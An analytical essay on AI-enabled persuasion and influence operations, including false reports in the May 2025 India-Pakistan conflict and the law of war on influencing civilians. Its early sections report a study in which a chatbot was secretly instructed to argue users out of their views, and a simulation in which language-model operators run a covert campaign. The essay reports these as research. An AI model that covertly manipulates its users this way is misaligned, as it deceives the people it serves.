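A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, because researchers pay them to read it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes "under enforced exposure".

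The effects of a real campaign are harder to measure. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on social media. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) examined how exposure to the agency's posts related to people's attitudes and voting in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, and found no detectable change in attitudes. Exposure was not random, so people who saw more of the posts may have differed from the rest in other ways. The study also covered only Twitter and could have missed a small effect. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the belief that the tweets changed opinion on a large scale.

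#### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, combined random assignment with something close to everyday use. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, but one of them finished with a single conversation openly meant to change their minds.

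The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

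Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to mention it. Even so, the chatbot never mentioned it to 40% of the group. Other subjects would have been even harder to bring up, since only 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.7% the war in Iran.

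Rarity explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition did not make up for their brevity. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities to argue received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

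Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would presumably lose more of them.

The 21-point and 1-point figures are easier to reconcile given how few people volunteer for a political argument. If 5% of a population had a conversation that moved support among them by 21 points, support in the whole population would move by about 1 point, and much of that might fade within months. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that one point can decide a close election, but their test concerned a company that controls a chatbot people already use. A foreign campaign would first have to get people to talk to its accounts.

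DiResta's review *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. This fits the case of the Russian-linked site DC Weekly, which published more after it adopted AI but did not become more persuasive.

### Audiences simulated by language models

When real audiences are hard to reach, some analysts question simulated ones, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did with their two invented groups in Latvia. Questioning hundreds of simulated people produces results that resemble an opinion poll. Researchers test the accuracy of these results by asking real members of the group the same questions and comparing the answers.

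Such comparisons have had mixed results. Hackenburg and Margetts cite one in which GPT-3 reproduced the views of some American groups, including their choice of presidential candidate. They also cite an evaluation of nine models on 22 American demographic groups, in which no model matched the groups' real spread of opinion, even when researchers told it to answer as a member of the group. When their university published the study, it quoted the view that accurate microtargeting would seem to need this ability to reproduce a group's opinions (University of Oxford, 2024). All the models in those tests are now old, and current ones may well do better.

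Training can push a model towards the most common view in a group, so that every simulated member gives the same answer. If 55% of a town's residents oppose a ceasefire and 45% support it, a hundred simulated residents might all oppose it. The simulation would be right about the majority, but an analyst looking for people open to a ceasefire would wrongly conclude that there were none.

Analysts would rely on simulations most for the audiences where they had the least evidence that simulation worked. Anyone can check a simulation of American voters against polls, but there may be no polls of conscripts in a closed country, which is the main reason for simulating them. The model was probably also trained on less of the conscripts' writing.

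Predictions of who will receive a message may be more reliable than predictions of who will be persuaded by it. Before the main part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues replayed each user's past conversations through the covert chatbot to see how often it would have raised basic income. The third of users with the most predicted mentions went on to receive an average of 1.87 covert arguments, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The replay predicted fairly well who would receive the arguments, but it did not predict who would be persuaded. It also used records of what real people had typed, which a simulation built from a written description lacks.

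#### IO Factory

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) went beyond simulated polls and simulated an entire campaign. Their system fills an artificial social network with "civilians", each run by a language model, and adds "operators" who post to push opinion in a chosen direction. For each of the two main designs, the researchers ran 13 pairs of simulations with 10,000 civilians per run. In each pair, only one run also had 1,000 operators and a hidden manager directing them. The difference between the two runs is the campaign's "lift".

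When a civilian encounters a relevant post, another language model judges it, and a fixed rule changes the civilian's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. The change is

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*,

where *p* is how persuasive the judge finds the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is how readily that civilian changes, *r* reduces the effect of repetition, *λ* is the general rate of change for the topic, *d* is the direction, and *γ* is the judge's confidence. Suppose that *p* is 0.6, *τ* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.8, *λ* is 0.1 and the other terms are 1. The post then moves the civilian by 0.024 points. If the researchers had set *λ* at 0.2, it would have moved the same civilian by 0.048.

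The simulated campaigns increased trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and reduced trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three results are statistically significant, but this means only that they recur when the simulation runs again. Their size depends on values the researchers chose, such as *λ*, and the researchers say that the figures do not estimate real persuasion. The campaigns also had one operator for every ten civilians. At that ratio, a campaign against Taiwan would need 2.3 million operators, about 50 times the number of fake accounts that the island's intelligence agency counted in 2025.

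IO Factory is more useful for studying how a campaign spreads and how defenders might notice it. Researchers can trace a change in a civilian's opinion back to a particular post, which they can almost never do on a real platform. They can also test the effect of changing one assumption, such as how the feed selects posts. The campaigns for Russia and for eating insects produced almost the same lift, yet civilians wrote roughly three times as many posts about Russia as about insects. If real platforms behave at all similarly, defenders who judge a campaign by how much people discuss its subject could overlook a less discussed one that is working just as well.

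### Soldiers and civilians in war

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid British and American volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not choose to take part may respond differently. Conscripts at the front and families under bombardment differ from these volunteers in more than nationality, and some of the differences would make persuasion harder while others could make it easier.

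Distrust is the most obvious obstacle. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT, when arguing against common misconceptions about economics, persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased. An enemy army asking soldiers to desert has a far worse reputation to overcome. Agreeing is also much more dangerous for a soldier. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a real action, but a deserter risks execution. Soldiers are also hard to reach, because a government can cut off the internet, as Iran's did, and a soldier whose officers inspect phones is unlikely to spend 14 minutes debating with a stranger.

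It matters less in war that persuasion fades. An effect that has largely disappeared after six months is of little use for changing a country's politics, but some wartime messages need to work for only a few minutes. A message that sends someone towards a bombed prison, or makes a frightened parent telephone a soldier, has its effect before any follow-up survey could measure it. People under attack also badly need information and may have few ways to check it, so the finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones is more worrying in war than in a paid survey about British policy. The modest results of the eight-week experiment are therefore no reassurance about an alert sent during an air raid.

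The experiments also tested persuasion by strangers or by a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already trusts. An operator can try to get round this by impersonating a trusted person. The Mojahedin network impersonated a real activist, while GoLaxy's planned personas would have had to build trust from nothing. None of these experiments measured how much more persuasive an AI is when it impersonates someone the audience trusts.

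## India and Pakistan in May 2025: false reports between nuclear powers

For four days in May 2025, India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery. Meanwhile, television channels, politicians and social media users spread false reports of captured cities, a destroyed port and a military coup. Some researchers wrote within days that such reports had made the fighting worse. There is good evidence that the reports frightened civilians, but much less that they changed what either government did.

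### The four days

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and accused India of staging the attack. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs what followed. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militants, avoiding military targets. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Over the next two nights India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones. Artillery and small-arms fire along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, killed more than 50 people during the conflict.

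Early on 10 May, India fired missiles at 11 Pakistani airbases and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. A ceasefire took effect at 5 p.m. Indian time. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died in the conflict, but *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study for the London think tank BASIC, calls it the two countries' most severe confrontation since their 1971 war.

### What people saw

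Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. They began with claims that fact-checkers had examined, then searched for related words in English, Hindi and Urdu. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts, and only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction written by X users. The figures suggest that corrections were scarce, but they don't show how common false posts were, because the researchers were searching for them.

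The most common technique on both sides was to reuse old pictures. Indian accounts passed off the bombing of Gaza as strikes on Pakistan, and Pakistani accounts did the same with an oil tanker explosion in Dubai. Others used video game footage, including a flight simulator clip that supposedly showed Pakistani jets going down over India and got 2.2 million views.

Some of the newer material was made with AI, including a picture of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi that received 9.6 million views and no Community Note. One deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat, and another showed a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Pakistani accounts spread AI-made images of Shivangi Singh, an Indian pilot, in captivity, though she had not been captured. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation,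 found many fakes that sexualised Indian servicewomen.

The foundation's founder, Nighat Dad, said the lip movements in one pro-Indian deepfake were nearly perfect and only its Urdu revealed it as fake, according to RNZ (2025). The video still reached television debates before anyone debunked it. Dad believed it had damaged Pakistani morale, but nobody seems to have measured that effect. By some counts, AI fakes were a small part of the problem. *Pakistan-linked social media handles target Indian institutions with warfare propaganda in 2025*, from the Indian fact-checking site NewsMeter, gives the site's total for the whole year as 120 AI-made items, with a spike from May.

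False reports of attacks frightened people in both countries. South Asian Voices describes a student in New Delhi who panicked when television falsely reported a Pakistani strike on Sopore, her home town in Kashmir. Footage said to show a naval attack on Karachi, which had not happened either, alarmed people there and in Peshawar.

### State campaigns, television and volunteers

Recorded Future's *Influence Operations and Conflict Escalation in South Asia* describes the two networks whose activity most resembled state campaigns. The company found over 900 inauthentic accounts in the pro-Indian network, Hidden Charkha, and over 300 in the pro-Pakistani network, Khyber Defender. Hidden Charkha blamed Pakistan for the Pahalgam attack within two hours. Its operators worked Indian office hours, with a lunch break. Recorded Future attributes Khyber Defender to Team 64, a Pakistani company and activist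 collective, but could not establish whether either government supervised the network that supported it. Both networks got very little engagement from real users, and Recorded Future concludes that they almost certainly failed to shape opinion.

Television gave false reports a much larger audience. Indian channels including Zee News and News18 reported that Indian forces had seized Islamabad and that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, was under arrest. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) also cites reports that separatists had taken Quetta, a provincial capital. Several outlets used a photograph of a 2023 naval exercise as evidence of an attack on Karachi's port, and an Indian government minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared it. One claim that the port was in ruins drew 2 million views in a week, according to ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). Pakistani channels also broadcast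 invented stories. Competition for viewers could explain most of these reports, even if no government ordered them.

These mistakes could harm people directly. Pakistani shelling killed Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a 46-year-old teacher at a religious school in the Indian district of Poonch. Several Indian channels then called him a terrorist when they reported his death. Local police called the reports "baseless and misleading".

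Some social media users spread falsehoods openly and out of patriotism. The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian outlet with about 460,000 followers on X, told them, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." It also told them to bury news that harmed India, even if it was true. Such volunteers can spread propaganda without working for a propaganda office. At about midnight on 12 May, several of the same accounts posted nearly identical claims of a radiation leak in Pakistan. This suggests coordination but does not show who organised it.

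Other people may have posted mainly to attract an audience. A table by Khan, Khan and colleagues lists 17 YouTube channels that posted false, hateful or sexualised material about the conflict. A business coach's channel accounts for 48.5 million of the 48.9 million views in the table, while large news channels mostly got tens of thousands. The table does not specify what was wrong with the coach's material, so the total is a poor measure of how many people saw false claims.

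### What the governments said and blocked

Censorship made reports harder to check. X blocked thousands of Pakistan-based accounts for users in India, and OONI's *Information Controls in India and Pakistan During the May 2025 Conflict* reports that some Indian networks blocked 12 news websites, including that of the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. But Pakistan lifted its ban on X as the fighting began, which the Pakistani channel Samaa described as a way to counter India's narrative.

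*Digital War* (Samuel and Sharma, 2025), a brief for an Indian defence institute, mentions that India's Press Information Bureau corrected false reports during the fighting, including a claim that Pakistan had knocked out 70% of India's power grid. That claim made India look weak. The government had less reason to quickly correct Indian channels that falsely announced the fall of Islamabad.

Official statements also conflicted on basic facts.

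| Question | India | Pakistan | Stimson Center's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did India's strikes of 7 May kill? | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Many militants are unlikely to have been present, as Pakistan had ample warning |
| How many aircraft did India lose that day? | Would not say | Six | Evidence supports up to four |
| Did Pakistan attack with drones on the nights of 7 and 8 May? | Yes | No | Probably, since videos and witnesses show Indian air defences firing on both nights |

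The Stimson Center found that India was more restrained than Pakistan about making claims it could not support. The third disagreement mattered most during the fighting because it determined whether India's next strikes looked like retaliation or a new attack.

### How false reports could make a war worse

Governments can escalate deliberately, by accident, or inadvertently, when they fail to foresee how an opponent will interpret their actions. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from India and Pakistan and concluded that the escalation in May 2025 was mainly deliberate, though the other risks were present. Her conclusion makes it less likely that false reports caused the escalation. But her interviewees did not make the decisions, and they may not know everything believed by the leaders who did.

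#### A leader believes a false report

In December 2016 AWD News, a website that published invented stories, quoted Moshe Yaalon as threatening to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story called him Israel's defence minister, but he had left office seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The hoax needed no AI, and a telephone call would have exposed it. It shows that a senior minister can believe a crude fake and respond in public before checking it, though posting a tweet is a much less serious step than ordering military action.

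Asif was defence minister again in May 2025. There is no public evidence that he or any other leader ordered an attack that month because of a false report. Many of the fakes were about a country's own forces or cities, so its leaders could easily check them. For example, India's cabinet knew that its navy had not attacked Karachi, and Pakistan's knew that Islamabad had not fallen.

False reports about an enemy's actions are harder to check. Indian channels including Aaj Tak reported that terrorists from Pakistan had carried out a suicide bombing in Rajouri, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Such an attack could have prompted a reprisal, but Indian authorities never confirmed it. India said its strikes on 8 May were a response to Pakistani drones. The radiation story could have been more dangerous if people had believed it during the fighting, but the posts appeared two days after the ceasefire.

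#### The public demands retaliation

Khan, Raj and Khan argue that disinformation pushed decision-makers into more rigid positions, but they identify no decision that it changed. In the best-documented case of a statement adding to the pressure, Pakistan's military denied attacking India with drones on the night of 7 May. Because of this denial, many Pakistanis saw India's strikes on Pakistani air defences the next morning as new aggression, while India considered them a reply. Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that day that their government should have hit back the night before.

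Pakistan may have issued the denial to look restrained, but the denial made its government look passive at home. But Pakistan's leaders knew what their own forces had done, and the complaints do not prove that domestic pressure led them to attack again.

Afterwards Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave a different reason for the final round. He told Reuters, in a report BusinessWorld carried, that India's strike on Nur Khan airbase, near the capital, "left us with no option but to retaliate". That strike did happen, but it may not have been decisive either, because hours earlier Pakistan's military spokesman had rejected calls for de-escalation and said the Indians "should take a hit".

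The best evidence on public reaction comes from Reddit. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, analysed 305,217 comments from ten communities about six crises. They used GPT-5.2 to label each comment's sentiment and central issue, such as security or civilian suffering. They compared the mix for each crisis using a distance that is zero when two mixes are identical. The distance was only 0.0074 between the Pulwama attack of February 2019 and Operation Sindoor, India's name for its strikes in May 2025. It was 0.2058 between Pulwama and India's change to Kashmir's constitutional status later in 2019.

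Convincing deepfakes were rare in early 2019, so if AI had transformed how people discussed these crises, discussion of the two military crises should look less alike. This is only weak evidence, because fakes could make people angrier without changing the mix. Not everybody wanted revenge. One popular comment on r/india asked why the Indian government had not evacuated villagers. But Reddit's users are not typical of either country, and only one of the ten communities was aligned with Pakistan.

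Khare and colleagues also studied 1,560 people who commented both inside and outside their usual group of communities. These people opposed the other side slightly more often when commenting outside that group. Letting Indians and Pakistanis read each other's posts might therefore have helped them check facts without making them friendlier.

#### A bluff looks like a real threat

On the morning of 10 May, reports said that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif denied it a few hours later. If the announcement was a bluff, India could have mistaken it for preparation to use nuclear weapons. There is no evidence that India did, and the Stimson Center found less open nuclear signalling than in many of the two countries' earlier crises.

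Washington was already alarmed before the meeting was reported. Vice President JD Vance had called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, the evening before, after the United States received worrying intelligence. The reports may have added urgency to the American diplomacy already under way, since the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Munir about half an hour after they appeared.

India's strike on Nur Khan carried a clearer risk of misunderstanding, even without a false report. The base is just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners, and Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended.

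#### Leaders stop believing real warnings

Fakes can also lead people to dismiss genuine information. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, raised this problem at a symposium in Honolulu in August 2026. He said his own staff had played tricks on him with AI deepfakes that outsiders probably could not have told from real recordings. He warned that doubt about what is true would make it harder for the United States to unite in deterring or resisting an attack. His command has also sought AI agents for its own influence operations.

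The Defense One headline *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* goes further than the remarks quoted in the article. Bradley spoke about confidence, military operations and deterrence, and the article gives no example of a fake that started or widened a war. His concern is plausible, but no government is known to have ignored a true warning in May 2025 because it suspected a fake.

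#### Talk of revolt looks like a plan for regime change

A government that thinks its enemy wants to overthrow it has less reason to show restraint. In 2026 Israel and the United States openly called on Iranians to overthrow their government. In May 2025 the reports of a coup in Islamabad and a separatist victory in Quetta could have led Pakistan's leaders to think India wanted to overthrow them, particularly if they assumed that Indian channels spoke for the Indian government.

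India's official message was quite different from the television reports. India called its first strikes "non-escalatory" and says it told Pakistan over a military hotline that it would stop if Pakistan did. Many Pakistani officials and analysts doubted India's stated motives, but there is no evidence that they took the reports as a statement of India's war aims.

#### Software leaves less time to decide

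Programs that monitor social media can alert a government to an attack before its own officers report it. In May 2025 they would also have picked up many reports of attacks that never happened. ISD found that X's chatbot, Grok, could not keep up with events when users asked it to check claims. A government might have better software and secret sources to check the reports against, but checking would still take time.

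There is no public evidence that automated monitoring of this kind hurried either government into a decision. On the final morning, Pakistan's director of military operations tried to call his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but the Indian officer was reportedly in a meeting, and they did not speak until 1:15 p.m. Faster alerts would not have shortened this four-hour delay, and could have delivered unconfirmed reports in the meantime.

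*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested what might happen if software made the decisions instead of only issuing alerts. Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries in a war game. All five escalated in some games, in ways that were hard to predict. The models are now old, and the researchers did not test how they would respond to planted false reports.

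### How influence operations could limit a war

In May 2025, both countries' influence campaigns accompanied air strikes instead of replacing them. The conflict therefore does not support the argument that influence operations may make wars less likely to escalate by giving governments an alternative to bombing. The founder of the Mossad's influence branch made a version of this argument when he said that exposing Iranian officials was cheaper than assassinating them.

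*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) gives the idea some indirect support. In its experiment, Americans were less willing to use force in response to a cyber attack than to a conventional attack that did comparable damage. People may be similarly reluctant to go to war over propaganda, but someone who believes a false report of a massacre won't see it as propaganda. A more direct test would show some people a false report of an attack, show others the same report with a correction, and compare how many in each group wanted to retaliate.

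Influence operations could also help leaders to stop fighting, because a leader who can claim success at home can accept a ceasefire without seeming to surrender. McClafferty includes "face-saving narratives" among the things that have restrained India and Pakistan in past crises, along with American mediation, confidence-building measures and the two countries' close but hostile relationship.

Both governments claimed success in May 2025. Modi said that India had established a "new normal" of striking back at terrorism, while Pakistan said that its counterstrikes had shown that deterrence worked. India announced the ceasefire without mentioning the United States, whose president had announced it about half an hour earlier. India's silence about its lost aircraft may also have helped, since an official admission could have brought calls for revenge. Even the covert networks presented their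 own side as strong enough to show restraint, but so few people responded that the networks can hardly have had much effect.

None of this shows that the false stories caused the ceasefire. American officials were pressing India and Pakistan to stop, and both countries had reason to fear another night of fighting. False claims of victory could even have made stopping harder, because viewers who believed India had captured Islamabad would have wondered why it was accepting a truce.

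The stories may also make the next crisis worse. India believes it proved it can strike Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, and Pakistan believes it proved it can match such strikes. One of McClafferty's interviewees called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis. McClafferty warns that India could take bolder steps next time and Pakistan could feel compelled to respond faster and with more force.

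## The law of war and the ethics of influencing civilians

The rules on how armies may fight come mainly from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I. These treaties and customary law make up international humanitarian law, or the law of war. Its drafters were thinking chiefly of shells, bombs and prisoners, so lawyers have to work out how it applies to phone alerts and fake accounts. It applies only in armed conflict. The Pentagon aimed its posts about Chinese vaccines at countries such as the Philippines, with which the United States was not at war, so vaguer peacetime rules apply to those posts.

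According to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), 169 states had joined Protocol I by April 2010. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. But customary law binds every state, and most lawyers think it includes the main rules below, though governments dispute some details.

### What the law of war allows and forbids

Armies may deceive their enemies. Article 37 of the protocol lists "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation" as lawful ruses, which would cover the invented army group of Operation Fortitude. The same article forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing his trust in the law's protection. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire commits perfidy, as does one who attacks while posing as a civilian. Such tricks make troops less willing to accept real surrenders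 or spare real civilians. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that the rule is narrower in the US military's legal manual, which may allow such tricks if the aim is only to capture someone.

Few influence campaigns amount to perfidy, because few of their lies are about legal protection. Suppose that Colonel Collins was right and Russian forces told Ukrainian parents that their sons were dead, so that the parents would call and gunners could locate the soldiers' phones. Neither the parents nor the soldiers were relying on the law to protect them when they made or answered those calls. Article 37 therefore probably permits the trick, despite its cruelty.

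Article 51(2) forbids violence, and threats of violence, whose main aim is to terrorise civilians. The purpose matters because lawful messages can also terrify people. An army that tells residents to leave before it shells a district will frighten them, but Article 57 requires such warnings unless circumstances do not permit them. The same message could be illegal if the army planned no attack and only wanted panic. *Foghorns of war* (Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, 2023), by two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of hackers who set off false air-raid alarms to keep a city in terror or drive its people out.

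The law gives soldiers less protection from fear than it gives civilians. The text that Julia Kirienko saw at Avdiivka, about finding bodies when the snow melts, threatened soldiers with death in battle, which an enemy may lawfully inflict. A Russian threat to take no prisoners, which Article 40 forbids, or to torture prisoners would have been illegal.

The law also forbids a party to encourage war crimes. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to psychological operations in 1986, when it ruled against the United States over a CIA manual for rebels in Nicaragua. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha explain that the court was concerned with encouragement given when unlawful acts were likely or foreseeable. A radio station that named civilians as militants, as the Russian operator in Bangui wanted to do, could break this rule if it knew soldiers would probably kill them.

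Even publishing accurate information can be illegal. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity", partly because publicity can endanger their families and the prisoners themselves after their release. An army that broadcasts an identifiable prisoner urging his comrades to surrender may therefore break the law even if he means every word. The AI-made pictures that falsely showed the Indian pilot Shivangi Singh in captivity are harder to classify, because they humiliated her in much the same way but she was not a prisoner.

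Beyond these limits, armies are fairly free to address civilians. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential experts' study of the law on cyber operations, leaflets and propaganda broadcasts are not generally illegal, even when they are aimed at civilians. Robin Geiss and Henning Lahmann quote the manual in a 2021 article for Just Security, a law website. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha add that a party to a conflict may incite civilians to oppose their own government, and that the law of war has no provision protecting the truth.

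An army may not bomb an object just to send a message. Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A prison's value as a symbol of oppression does not meet that test. The Mossad wanted to bomb Iranian power stations and factories in the hope that hungry people would revolt. That hope does not meet the test either, though some of those sites may have been lawful targets on other grounds.

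#### The duty of constant care

Article 57 requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Its detailed precautions, such as checking the target and weighing the expected civilian deaths, apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as acts of violence. A false message is not violent in itself, even if someone dies because of it. Geiss and Lahmann give the example of a person who drinks methanol after reading that it cures Covid. They point out that the person still has to decide to drink it, which makes it difficult to treat the message as an attack.

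The general duty of constant care applies even when there is no attack, so it is probably the most useful rule for judging messages that put civilians in danger. A government could argue that a social media post is not part of a military operation, but this would be hard for NATO members to argue because their own doctrine makes information activities part of operations and has staff forecast the side effects. The duty's main weakness is that Article 57 does not specify how much care is enough.

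Geiss and Lahmann imagine a wartime campaign that secretly alters a country's news sites, rewrites its academic studies and sends inflammatory messages to susceptible people, until nobody trusts the press or the government. Such a campaign might break no clear rule of the law of war, which mostly concerns physical harm. They want governments to consider protecting "civilian information spaces", but admit that a new rule is unlikely soon. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* (2025) proposes accepting such operations and mitigating their harm.

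A narrow ban on lies about shelter, evacuation, medical care and aid seems more practical than a broad ban on corrupting public debate. Such lies can kill people and are fairly easy to define. Governments could easily use the broader ban against foreign journalists and critics, and India and Pakistan were already blocking each other's media in May 2025.

### Sovereignty and coercion in peacetime

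In peacetime, a state must respect other states' sovereignty and must not intervene coercively in their affairs. Most governments that have taken a position hold that sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain holds that it is only a principle behind more specific rules, such as the ban on intervention. On this view, a covert campaign in a friendly country is lawful unless it breaks one of those rules.

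In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a prohibited intervention must concern matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and must use coercion, but the court did not define coercion. One government can coerce another by threatening to cut off its gas supply unless it changes its policy. It can also coerce by taking the decision away, for example by secretly altering the vote count in an election. Covert persuasion differs from both because voters who have read a lie still choose how to vote.

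Experts disagree about whether influence operations should count as coercion even if they don't meet the traditional standard. *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, concludes that operations using automated accounts to sway American opinion did not meet that standard because they involved no ultimatum or direct pressure on the government. However, it considers the standard inadequate. Wheatley (2020) argues in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* that disinformation intended to manipulate a population's views is already coercion. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Gary Corn likewise argues for treating strategic covert deception as coercion. Germany accepts that cyber measures short of force can be coercive, depending on their scale and effect.

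Wheatley and Corn have a point, because a lie can prevent people from making the choice they would otherwise have made, much as a threat can. But governments routinely mislead foreign audiences, and a rule that made all of this illegal would be widely ignored. A test based on scale and effect avoids that problem, but investigators can seldom measure how many minds a campaign changed. The American accounts that averaged half a like per tweet would probably be legal under such a test, whatever their operators intended.

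In June 2021 (on 2 June, according to Just Security's *Oxford Statement on Cyber and International Law*), more than 100 international lawyers signed a statement on information operations, which ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* reproduces. The signatories agreed that international law applies to these operations in full, and that states must not engage in propaganda for war or incitement to violence. They also called on states to refrain from operations that would violate sovereignty or non-intervention, but they did not specify which operations would, and so left the argument about coercion unsettled.

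The statement also tells states not to violate people's rights to life, health, privacy and freedom of thought through information operations, but limits this to people "within their jurisdiction". It is disputed whether someone in Manila who reads an American post is within American jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights once held that even bombing people abroad did not bring them within a state's jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a much broader view and extends the right to life to people abroad whom a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. The United States has long resisted applying human rights treaties outside its territory.

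### Three acts

#### An appeal to soldiers to defect

Appeals to defect are clearly lawful. An army may shoot enemy soldiers, so it may also try to talk them out of fighting, and it may lie to them about how the war is going. It may not lure soldiers out with a promise of safety in order to kill them, which would be perfidy. Article 41 separately forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender.

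The BadeSaba alerts to Iranian soldiers probably stayed within these limits, but they show that a lawful appeal may offer little protection to those who follow it. A soldier who simply leaves his barracks has not surrendered, and a pilot overhead cannot tell him from a soldier moving to a new position. The alerts also urged people to join a "People's Army". Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Winther and Nilsson similarly conclude that Russian forces may in some circumstances lawfully attack Ukrainian civilians who report Russian movements through phone apps, and could put those they capture on trial.

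The legality of the hack itself is less certain than that of the messages. According to the ICRC's *Cyber operations and harmful information*, states have yet to settle whether civilian data have the same protection as civilian objects, and whether disrupting a computer system without physical damage counts as an attack.

#### A false assurance that a bombed area is safe

The legality of a false assurance depends on who sends it and what they know. If an army tells civilians that an area is safe while it plans to strike there again, it clearly breaks the duty of constant care. Its planners would also have to include the people the assurance had drawn there when they weighed the expected civilian deaths. If they wanted those people to die, they would be guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians.

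The messages about Evin Prison are a harder case. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* reports that the posts told people the area was safe and the attack had ended. The attack had ended, since the calls to go there began 18 minutes after the last strike, but the damaged building and armed guards were still dangerous. If Israel ran the network, it probably still failed to take constant care, since anyone could have foreseen that guards might shoot at a crowd. Its lawyers could reply that a post on X was not a military operation, or that Israel was not responsible for what Iranian guards might do. They could also say that people were free to stay at home, but this is a poor defence because people who believe a false assurance have not knowingly accepted the risk.

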